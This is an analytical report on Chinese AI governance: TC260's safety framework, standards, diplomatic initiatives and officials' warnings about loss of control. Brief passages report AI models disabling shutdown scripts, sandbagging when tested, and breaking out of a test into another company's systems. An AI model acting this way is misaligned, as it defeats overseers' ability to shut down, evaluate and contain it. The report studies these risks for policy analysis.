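| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might in future try to seize control from humans | This might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; humans should keep the final decision |
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Training data may already contain such knowledge, and search tools can find more |
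| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model spread to products built on it | Criminals can also train "malicious models" more easily |
| Jobs | AI is changing "traditional views on employment" | AI is causing a marked fall in demand for traditional labour |

The largest change in version 2.0 concerned loss of control. TC260 added a governance principle on preventing it and put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap". Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, and commentators in that position have good reason to praise the document. Their remarks show that the CAC was content for readers to notice the theme, but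 not how highly the CAC ranks it.

Version 1.0 of the framework already recommended excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. Sheehan and Singer highlight this recommendation in version 2.0, which repeats it in nearly the same words and adds an explanation of how knowledge of these weapons gets into AI systems.

TC260's treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also changed. In version 1.0, it mainly recommended open-source technology as a way to make supply chains more secure. Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open weights. TC260 was blunter in version 3.0, acknowledging that people can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. Open models are one of the Chinese industry's main strengths, so this admission is more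 credible than a warning about a rival's products. TC260 also criticised closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, because outsiders struggle to audit them.

Version 3.0 also treats loss of control as a present risk rather than a future one. TC260 cited reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue their tasks, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test. It called for research into shared norms for catastrophic risk, which commits China to studying limits but not to accepting any. The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages in Chinese, is about AI agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains the new focus by noting that agents' actions in virtual space now have tangible real-world effects.

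### What the countermeasures would cost a developer

These recommendations are evidence of restraint only if a developer racing ahead would rather not follow them. The burdens listed in the table are rough judgments.

| Recommendation | Version | Likely cost to a racing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude sensitive weapons data from training | 1.0 and 2.0 | Moderate: filtering work and perhaps some lost scientific ability |
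| Register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | 1.0 | Moderate: regulators would learn about the strongest models |
| Remove features that people might abuse, and keep services within a preset scope | 1.0 | High, if regulators applied it strictly to general-purpose models |
| Install circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations | 2.0 | Low to moderate: engineering work, and lost business after a shutdown |
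| Keep the ability to return to an earlier version | 1.0 | Low: most companies would want this anyway |
| Strengthen the assessment of flaws passed on by open models | 2.0 | Almost none |

The most concrete request is to exclude weapons data from training data. Heavy filtering may weaken a model's scientific ability, because dangerous chemistry and biology overlap with the ordinary kind. But a Chinese government racing to lead in AI would also want to keep weapons knowledge away from terrorists, so the measure is useful for safety but gives little evidence of whether Beijing would slow down.

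Companies would readily install a circuit breaker that they alone control, since it would protect them when a product malfunctions. They would have much more to lose if a regulator could use it to halt a training run.

The recommendation most relevant to a slowdown is to register AI systems above a capacity threshold, because governments could not enforce a ceiling on training without knowing who had the most powerful systems. TC260 wanted registered systems to have safety protection throughout their life cycle, including research and development. But it gave no figure for the threshold, and China's existing registration scheme applies to services offered to the public, regardless of their capability.

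TC260's weakest recommendations concern open models, where following its own reasoning would hurt Chinese companies most. Version 1.0 advises tracing the end use of AI systems to keep them out of weapons production. A company can do that when customers use a model on its servers, but not after they have downloaded the weights. Applying the advice strictly would therefore mean withholding the strongest open models, which would make Chinese companies less popular abroad. In version 2.0, TC260 proposed only better assessment of the flaws that open models pass on. Sheehan and Singer call its countermeasures for open models "unsatisfying".

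### From guidance to obligation

The Framework affects companies mainly through technical standards. Most are only recommended until a regulator uses them, but some are mandatory from the start. TC260 was already writing AI standards before the Framework, including requirements that providers of generative AI services assess their training data and their models' output and refusals to answer.

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that mapped the existing and future standards needed to implement the Framework. Work on labelling AI-generated content moved fastest. Version 1.0 had recommended "explicit and implicit labels", meaning visible marks and information hidden in the file. A mandatory standard requiring both took effect in September 2025.

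This is the clearest case of the Framework's advice becoming mandatory, and it took only a year. But the CAC had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, so the Framework probably sped up or organised work that had already begun. Labels also help the authorities trace content, and they do not slow the training of better models.

Work on the grading system has gone more slowly. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for the system. A year later, version 3.0 still had an appendix of grading principles, and officials again stressed that safety measures should match the level of risk.

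Other work has focused on applications. In June 2026 the market regulator announced seven national standards for connecting AI agents, covering topics such as how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. According to 赵 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, they should help companies cut custom development and bring products to market sooner. The standards also include identity checks and tracing, which would help investigators after an incident. On 18 July, TC260's working group on AI safety met at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and safety standards for six fields were about to be released for public comment, according to a news digest on the Chinese portal Sina.

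### How many standards address catastrophe

Ten documents issued between the first Framework and December 2026 are well enough described to classify by their main subject:

| Main subject | Number | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Content, data or cybersecurity | 3 | The labelling standard, the GB/T 45654 requirements for generative AI services, and the emergency guide |
| Connecting AI agents | 7 | The standards of June 2026 |
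| Weapons, loss of control or other catastrophic risks | 0 | None |

There are more than ten standards in total, since TC260 and other committees issue many on narrower subjects. The count of zero standards devoted to catastrophic risk is more reliable, because such a standard would have attracted a lot of attention from specialists who follow TC260. Some of the ten would still help in a catastrophe. The emergency guide, for instance, covers AI-enabled cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues, who looked at laws and regulations as well as standards, likewise found that China's measures mainly target content and security harms.

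One explanation is that standards on catastrophic risk are harder to write. An inspector can easily see whether a picture has a label, but scientists are still working out how to test whether a model could escape control. Sheehan and Singer say that the science of measuring AI safety is immature worldwide and that China is behind America in evaluating frontier risks. If this is the main obstacle, standards on catastrophic risk should follow as tests improve.

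The other explanation is that the CAC cares more about content and cybersecurity, in which case better tests would not change much. The Party's long-standing concern with content makes this plausible. Two years is too short to tell which explanation is right, since some of the missing tests are quite basic. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped to draft version 3.0 of the Framework, told the state broadcaster CCTV that China urgently needed regular, professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

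Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said the drafters want a testing system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The Straits Times noted that China's standards allow for outside assessment, but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. Such a monitor could notice a dangerous training run while it was under way, which a check on a finished product would miss.

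### Domestic roadmap or diplomatic brochure

Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework is meant for a domestic audience, mainly because it was launched at a Chinese cybersecurity week and because standards followed version 1.0. The proposal China took to the United Nations a week after releasing version 2.0 was the separate and vaguer AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, in which it urged other countries to spread AI through their economies as China was doing. In 2026, TC260 again chose the cybersecurity week, this time in Jinan, to release version 3.0.

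Much of the framework consists of practical instructions that would be of little use to a diplomat. In version 1.0, TC260 told developers how to write test reports, and told government departments and other users in key sectors to be ready to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. Such routine detail is good evidence that TC260 expected Chinese engineers and managers to read the document.

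There is considerable evidence that the Framework is also aimed at a foreign audience, beyond the official English texts and the stated link to the Initiative. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented version 2.0 to English-speaking readers of the official *Science and Technology Daily* as a guide to working together. Hong told *China Daily*'s readers that measures such as labelling and deepfake detection showed China's "openness and willingness to cooperate".

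Some passages also directly serve Chinese diplomacy. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed studying an AI safety alliance that would give developing countries more say. In version 3.0, it named the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, as a platform for international work. The complaint about export controls, already in version 1.0, is aimed at Washington, though Chinese developers can also draw a practical lesson from it about finding other suppliers.

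Sheehan and Singer think the Framework guides domestic readers and also lets China lead by example, without preparing for any specific international agreement. That seems right for the document as a whole, though the intended reader evidently changes from passage to passage.

The Framework is modest evidence of the government's intentions because it addresses a domestic audience. Orders to officials reveal more than speeches abroad for the same reason. A warning about runaway AI may lead Chinese specialists to propose standards and companies to spend money on tests, and a government that did not want these things would have to restrain its own experts. But non-binding guidance permits specialists to act and does not require them to, so the Framework is much weaker evidence than a Politburo order to write a particular rule.

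Whether China acted on a recommendation is better evidence of commitment than whom the recommendation was written for. China turned the advice on labelling into a legal duty within a year. TC260 has listed loss of control as a risk since September 2024, but no standard devoted to it has followed. This suggests that TC260's specialists take catastrophe increasingly seriously, but that the authorities have yet to require companies to do much to prevent it. Sheehan and Singer similarly judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, though they allowed that its technical work might be making the safety rhetoric more substantial. A standard that required developers to test for self-replication before continuing to train a model would be a much stronger sign of restraint than a sharper warning in version 4.0 of the framework.

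### The Framework against the six questions

- **Issuer's rank.** Low. TC260 cannot order a company or ministry to do anything, although the CAC's guidance makes regulators likely to use its work.
- **Intended reader.** Mainly Chinese regulators, standards drafters and developers. The passages on cooperation and export controls are also for foreigners.
- **Specificity.** High on risks and uneven on remedies. TC260 describes particular ways in which models have misbehaved, but its threshold for registering powerful systems has no number.
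- **Cost to an insincere state.** Small. A China racing to lead in AI would also want content labels, secure systems and fewer terrorists with weapons knowledge. Tracing the use of open models would cost it more, because companies would have to stop releasing the strongest ones.
- **Outside checkability.** Better than for the Party's statements. Foreigners can read the published standards, and they can download Chinese open models and test them for weapons knowledge. They cannot inspect the training data or see whether a company's circuit breakers work.
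- **Follow-through.** Strong on labelling, partial on testing and grading, and so far missing on catastrophic risk, for which China had issued no dedicated standard by December 2026.

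## The Global AI Governance Initiative and China's diplomacy

Unlike the other three statements, the Initiative is aimed mainly at foreign governments. Chinese diplomats have since built on it, and by December 2026 they had added an action plan, a proposal at the United Nations and a new international organisation with 38 founding members. At each step, China could have accepted a duty that outsiders could hold it to.

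### October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in a keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Most of the governments attending were from developing countries. The US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before. The new rule came too late for the drafters to have been responding to it, but they evidently had in mind the first American controls, imposed a year earlier.

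Two weeks later Britain held the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and China signed the declaration there. By then, China had already circulated its own text, which its ambassador to the UN had sent to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The letter was filed under agenda items ranging from sustainable development to the treaty banning biological weapons. Such a letter puts a text on the UN's record but creates no obligation for the sender.

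That November Gao Lin, a senior CAC official, told a TC260 meeting how to put the Initiative into practice. SESEC lists four suggestions. One was to use it as a guide for writing standards, which TC260 later said it had done in the Framework. The other three were to feature it in international exchanges, to organise research and discussions at major events, and to promote it on various platforms. Gao was speaking to Chinese standards experts, so the list is a fairly candid guide to what the CAC thought the Initiative was for, which was mostly publicity.

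### The eleven proposals

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals after a short preamble. The table sorts them by who would mainly have to act, though some could go in two groups.

| Proposal | Group | Could an outsider show that China had broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI for human wellbeing and use it on problems such as climate change | Shared duty | No |
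| Respect other countries' sovereignty and laws; no AI disinformation or interference | Demand on others | Sometimes, if investigators trace a campaign |
| Fight misuse by terrorists and criminals; be "prudent and responsible" with military AI | Shared duty | No |
| Equal rights to develop AI; open source; no blocs, monopolies or coercive measures | Demand on others | Yes, if China restricted its own exports |
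| Test AI by level of risk; keep it under human control | Shared duty | Hardly, without a stated test or limit |
| Write laws to protect privacy and data | Shared duty | Partly, since laws are public |
| Avoid discrimination in data and design | Shared duty | Partly, by testing models |
| Set up ethical review and accountability | Shared duty | Partly, since rules are public |
| Decide by consensus and respect national differences | Shared duty | Hardly |
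| Use AI to control the risks of AI | Shared duty | No |
| More say and more help for developing countries; discuss a governing institution at the UN | Offer | No, without an amount or date |

Strictly speaking, the Global AI Governance Initiative does not bind China to anything. Its official English text does not mention China after the letterhead and never uses the words "will" or "shall". "We" sometimes means the Chinese government, as in "we oppose", and sometimes means everyone. The eight shared duties would therefore apply to China only as much as to any other country, and China already wanted some of them for itself. For example, it had passed a law on personal data in 2021.

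The Global AI Governance Initiative comes closest to promising restraint when it says that AI should always remain under human control. It gives this duty to "R&D entities", meaning the laboratories that build AI, and does not ask governments to enforce it. It also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be careful with military AI. That includes China, but the text requires only a responsible attitude, which a military could honestly claim to have towards almost any weapon.

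The proposal to agree on rules only by consensus would protect China from stricter duties later, because any country could block a rule it dislikes. The Global AI Governance Initiative also calls for "full respect" for differences in national policy.

China was much more specific about what others should stop doing. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers that disrupt the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The obvious target was the United States, which had cut China off from the best chips and persuaded allies to help. In the proposal on sovereignty, China asks foreign companies to obey local law, which in China includes censorship.

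China spoke most warmly about developing countries. It called for them to receive assistance, equal rights and a larger voice in AI governance, and it supported UN discussions about a new institution. But it gave few details and did not say how much assistance it would provide.

### The Action Plan and the "AI+" proposal

China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published a plan promoting American AI exports. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). The full text, published by Xinhua as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by describing AI as an "international public good". Xi had described it the same way to the Politburo three months earlier.

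Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI through computing infrastructure, data, industrial uses, open-source software and training. One point covers safety, recommending risk testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. These measures are more practical than anything in the Initiative, and governments could build cooperation on them. But the plan sets no limit on AI development and no deadline for the safety work. A conference formally released the plan, so a foreign government with a complaint would not know which Chinese ministry had to answer it.

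The AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which China took to the UN that September, required even less of China. A government racing to lead in AI would gladly help other countries adopt it, so the proposal doesn't show whether China would slow down.

Two months later, China brought the Initiative back to the UN in a paper for a panel of the UN's science and technology commission in Geneva (China, 2025). The paper carried the Initiative's title and began with its original preamble, which Chinese diplomats had not tightened despite two years of rapid progress in AI.

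### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the organisation on the day it released the Action Plan. Xi repeated the proposal at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in November 2025, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found the details still sparse. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

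China and 28 other countries signed that day, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, followed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. The United States had not signed, and the original group included no major Western democracy.

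China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The one-sentence decision contains no reservations. China was the first member to ratify, which Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called proof of "sincere willingness and firm commitment".

Ratification creates legal duties, unlike the Initiative and the Action Plan, but its importance depends on what those duties require. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that promotes cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. Xinhua reported that the agreement covers the organisation's aims, functions, structure, membership and decision-making, and that joining would not place "unnecessary" limits on any member's AI development. Neither summary mentions inspections,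 required reports or penalties.

The organisation's first priority is to help developing countries acquire AI. It will also match countries that need technology with those that have it, encourage members to pursue their own "AI+" programmes, and support the UN's role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists aligning technical standards. That could give the organisation some influence, because a country that builds its systems to a Chinese standard will find it easier to keep buying Chinese systems.

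In his July speech at the conference, Xi made a more definite promise of 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. This is probably the easiest promise in the series to hold China to, because outsiders can count training places. It is also a promise to spread AI skills, and keeping it would not slow work at any Chinese laboratory.

The organisation is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) points out. This is awkward for Beijing because in 2023 China backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an institution to govern AI. China broke no promise, since it had only supported discussions, and it still takes part in the UN's own talks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spared Beijing embarrassment by attending the signing and calling the organisation a "natural development" of the Initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind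 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Observers disagree about how much harm the parallel body will do. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two readings. In the first, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, its training and computing projects would complement a fund that Guterres has proposed. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part, thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second is right about what the body will do.

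*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, includes the views of three experts. One of them, Veronika Blablová, sees the organization mostly as a new framework for projects that China already ran with individual countries. She expects it to bring China more partners, openings for Chinese AI and a "standing constituency" for its positions at the UN. She also says it could make AI safer if it led to stricter testing of Chinese models.

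### What marks a statement as positioning

The clearest sign of positioning in the Global AI Governance Initiative is that other countries would have to make the concessions. If every country followed its proposal against blocs and coercive measures, the United States would have to drop its chip controls, and Chinese companies would get the hardware they lack. In 2023 China had little to give up in return. It would have welcomed this exchange just as readily whether it was racing to develop AI or holding back.

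Vague verbs are another sign of positioning, because they make it hard to show a breach. The drafters used "should" almost everywhere and "must" only once, for the principle of developing AI "for good". They asked countries to "promote", "encourage" and "gradually establish". Diplomats from every country write this way, often because firmer wording would not win agreement, so vagueness alone proves little. But China did not have to negotiate the Initiative with anyone, so it could have written "China will" wherever it liked. It was also noticeably more exact about American conduct than about its own.

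China presented its proposals at a Belt and Road meeting, at a Chinese trade and policy conference, and at the UN, where developing countries are the majority. These choices make sense if China wanted support from developing countries. If it were offering to limit its strongest models, it would need to talk to the United States above all, because only the United States could match the offer. According to Graylin, in the 1,500-odd submissions to the UN's first AI dialogue in July 2026, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to building up their own AI abilities. China was offering to help governments build those abilities.

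Finally, a statement is probably positioning if the speaker benefits whether or not anyone complies. China looked generous regardless of how Washington responded, and it would have gained access to chips if Washington had lifted its export controls after October 2023. Washington kept the controls, which gave China a grievance that many developing countries share. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, says China's promotion of open models could also benefit it commercially by making these models the global default and weakening American companies' pricing power.

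A sincere government could still write a text with all four features, since it might want chips and votes as well as safety. But China had enough reason to issue the Initiative even if it didn't care about safety, so the text should barely change an observer's estimate of China's sincerity.

### Whether the words can bind China later

The best reply to this scepticism is that positioning can bind a government later, a process political scientists call rhetorical entrapment. A state promotes a principle for its own advantage and gains standing with other states and observers by doing so. When it later wants to break the principle, others quote its words, and it must either comply or lose some of that standing. The state has more to lose if its positioning was more successful.

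The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 largely to win recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and accepted language on human rights in exchange. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then organised around that language, and Western governments raised it at a series of follow-up conferences. The new organisation in Shanghai could similarly give 37 other governments a place to remind China of what it has said.

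China's export policy is a good test because the Initiative is unusually clear on the subject. In 2023 China called for AI technologies to be publicly available "under open-source terms" and opposed barriers in the supply chain. In July 2026, the same month Xi praised open source in Shanghai, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and semiconductor technology. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Graylin noted that Beijing might be about to copy the restrictions it condemns.

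Beijing adopted AI export controls despite its stated principle. By 29 October, Concordia AI was explaining "China's new AI export controls" to its readers, though it concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. Commercial interest is the simpler explanation for the survival of open models, since Chinese companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and the heads of Chinese laboratories described openness to Graylin as a business matter. The principle might still have softened the policy, because an outright ban would have embarrassed Xi in front of the countries he had just addressed. On this evidence entrapment mostly failed, although the controls are too recent to show whether members of the new organisation will object.

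Entrapment would not have produced restraint even if it had worked, because it can only hold a government to what it said, and the Initiative's firmest commitments are to openness and access. If China kept these commitments, it would release its strongest models to everyone. Withholding a dangerous model from foreign buyers might be safer, but China's critics could cite the Initiative to object.

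The words on human control are more useful for safety but much harder to hold China to, because nobody has said what would count as losing control. Commitments by companies show that precise wording helps outsiders identify a breach but doesn't ensure compliance. Chinese developers were among those that signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported the following year that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The companies faced few consequences.

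A shared testing standard might do better. Several people Graylin spoke to in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. If China sponsored such a standard through its new organisation, foreigners could use it to test Chinese open models and publish the results, so others would be judging China by a standard it had backed. By early December 2026, China had not sponsored one.

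### The Initiative against the six questions

- **Issuer's rank.** High. Xi announced it himself, but the Foreign Ministry, which published it, has no authority over Chinese AI developers.
- **Intended reader.** Foreign governments, and those of developing countries above all. Chinese standards bodies also use it as a guide.
- **Specificity.** Low on safety and higher on the conduct of rivals. The 5,000 training places came almost three years later and concern the spread of AI.
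- **Cost to an insincere state.** Close to nothing. A racing China would also want chips, foreign customers and allies at the UN, and the new organisation helps with the last two.
- **Outside checkability.** Poor on human control. Foreigners can check China's export rules and count its training places, neither of which reveals whether it would slow down.
- **Follow-through.** Strong in diplomacy, where China turned a speech into a treaty in under three years. None of the later steps added a limit on Chinese AI, and the new export controls sit badly with the original text.

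## Warnings about loss of control from Xi Jinping, ministers and Qiushi

Technical specialists wrote the first detailed official Chinese description of runaway AI. TC260's Framework of September 2024 included a scenario in which AI copies itself and competes with people for control. An expert later explained version 2.0 of the Framework on the CAC's website and wrote of loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the second half of 2026, Xi Jinping, a minister and the Party's leading journal, Qiushi, all discussed the dangers of AI, but only Qiushi's warning was as strong as the specialists'.

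| Author and date | Wording on loss of control | Author's rank | Intended reader | What it orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 17 July 2026 | AI should "always remain under human control" | Leader of Party and state | Foreign governments, then Chinese officials | Nothing specific; asks all countries to build laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | None reported; Chen wrote about hostile people using AI | Minister of State Security | Chinese internet regulators | Nothing; recommends a monitoring platform, security reviews and faster lawmaking |
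| "Qing Yuan" in *Qiushi*, 16 November 2026 | AI may develop its own goals and threaten human survival | Unknown; probably a pen name | Party officials | Nothing; recommends safety "red lines" and international projects |

### Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi gave the opening speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He then made four points, on open innovation, risk, exchange between civilisations and global governance. He raised human control in the point on risk.

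Xi had introduced the phrase almost three years earlier, with the Initiative in October 2023. The vocabulary around it was newer. Xi asked for close attention to both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, categories that TC260 uses in the Framework. He also seems to have repeated to the conference the formula he had given the Politburo in April 2025. Two later commentaries on the speech contain an identical sentence calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control, and both writers almost certainly copied it from Xi. Xi thus used the specialists' terms, but their scenario of an AI that seeks power does not appear in Reuters' account of the speech or in the passages that the two commentators quote.

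Xi addressed "countries" in general, so he gave no Chinese ministry a task. The speech still matters inside China because officials have to treat Xi's words as guidance, whatever the audience. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, a stage some way short of a draft law.

### Chen Yixin on American models

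Chen runs the ministry that handles intelligence and counter-espionage. His article appeared in a magazine that the CAC publishes, so he was writing mainly for the people who regulate China's internet. The article is therefore probably a better guide to official worries than a speech to foreign delegates.

The minister's reported concerns are mostly about what people do with AI. Besides online agitation, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) lists malicious software that is easier to write, foreign intelligence agencies that harvest Chinese data, and Chinese users who paste sensitive material into foreign chatbots. The minister also complained about countries that restrict access to advanced technology. China Daily's summary does not mention AI escaping human control.

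Reuters reported that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious potential risks to China's critical information infrastructure. China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, referred only to "some countries and organizations" with such abilities. Its editors may have softened the passage for foreign readers a week before Xi met Trump, or they may just have shortened it.

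This kind of danger gives China a reason to race. If American models can find weaknesses in Chinese power grids, China's security services will want a model at least as good to find and repair them first. Chen recommended more research into chips and basic software. His most useful proposal for restraint was to speed up legislation covering AI research and development as well as use, since rules on products alone would miss a dangerous model that a company did not release. But he did not say what such laws should forbid.

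In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke relied on Chen's article to argue that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. That is a fair reading of Chen, but his article is weak evidence of what the whole leadership thinks, because a minister whose job is to catch spies and prevent unrest would write about those threats whatever his colleagues thought about runaway AI.

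### The essay in Qiushi

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the CPC Central Committee's theory journal. In its issue of 16 November 2026, a writer called Qing Yuan (青原) described AI risks that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. More alarming still, Qing Yuan wrote, frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this might even threaten human survival.

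An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until progress is too fast for humans to understand. Qing Yuan's term was 智能爆发, and some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). On that reading, Qing Yuan meant only very fast progress. The usual meaning fits the rest of the essay better, because Qing Yuan had already written that advanced AI agents show signs of continuous self-evolution.

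The proposed remedies are surprisingly mild given this warning. Qing Yuan wanted "red lines" for safety but did not say where they should be, and also wanted to leave industry reasonable room for experiments. Because Beijing and its rivals distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommended that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This resembles Kydd's advice to start with small agreements. It would also delay any agreement on the danger Qing Yuan called the most alarming.

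### How much authority the essay has

*Qiushi* publishes writers of very different rank, so an article's authority depends more on who signed it than on the journal. Nearly every issue opens with an article by Xi, usually an edited speech, which officials have to study. Articles signed by the journal's editorial department often explain Xi's article and rank just below it. A minister who writes for *Qiushi* sets out the ministry's policy. Experts have less authority. In May 2026 the journal carried an article on AI competition by Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Yu signed it with his name and office, so readers knew whose opinion it was. He stressed that CPC Central Committee leaders see faster AI development as a strategic question for China.

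Qing Yuan has no stated office and is probably a pen name. Party publications often use pen names for articles that their staff or a group of officials have written together. This lets an institution publish an idea without committing any leader to it, so nobody would have to retract anything if the Politburo later wanted to play down the danger.

Qiushi, the CPC Central Committee's journal, also publishes commentaries on its website that never appear in the printed issue, and these have less authority. On 24 July, a week after Xi's speech, the site published a commentary by a writer called Zhong Yan (钟言) on OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Zhong Yan wrote that a growing number of people saw loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI was not an option. Zhong Yan also blamed the United States for caring too little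 about safety and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation.

The November essay ranks above that commentary because it was in print. It is also more credible because Qing Yuan's sentence on human survival names no country, whereas Zhong Yan used loss of control to criticise a rival, which any government has an incentive to do. The sentence was evidently deliberate. On 27 November, after censors had had 11 days to object, the website of the CPC Central Committee journal reran the part of the essay on risks as a separate item, with the sentence intact and the remedies left out.

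### Two readings of the essay

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan had not expected Beijing to think this way. In September he told Thompson that Americans fit every AI accident and breakthrough into a story about approaching AGI, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Two months later, a Party journal had fitted recent incidents into a story much like the American one.

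The opposing view, which jacquesthibs also describes, is that the essay gives the journal's view and does not signal a change of policy. The essay contains no call to slow down. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were pursuing the process that Qing Yuan warned about. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, "a very plain idea". If the government had treated the warning as policy, it would have responded to both companies.

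Both views can be right because Sheehan's is about what Party members may now say, while the sceptical view is about what the Party intends to do. A writer in *Qiushi* has told officials that AI might end human life, so an engineer or regulator can raise the subject at work more safely than before. But the essay is little evidence of what the Party intends to do.

Qing Yuan's mention of human survival adds more than another repetition of Xi's phrase would have, because nothing in the reported text of Xi's speech required it. Somebody chose to add it, and the editors kept it. The words on survival would be much harder to disown if they next appeared under Xi's own name or in a Politburo summary, so those are the places to watch.

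### The reaction to American calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models. China's reaction looks like a useful test, because Chinese leaders had said throughout the summer that AI must stay under control.

The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The *Global Times*, a Party-owned tabloid, also attacked American motives, describing a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial that Reuters covered in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

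Amodei had given them grounds for criticism, because he also wanted Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He accepted that slowing AI worldwide would eventually need China's cooperation, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that China was expected to slow down first and negotiate from further behind.

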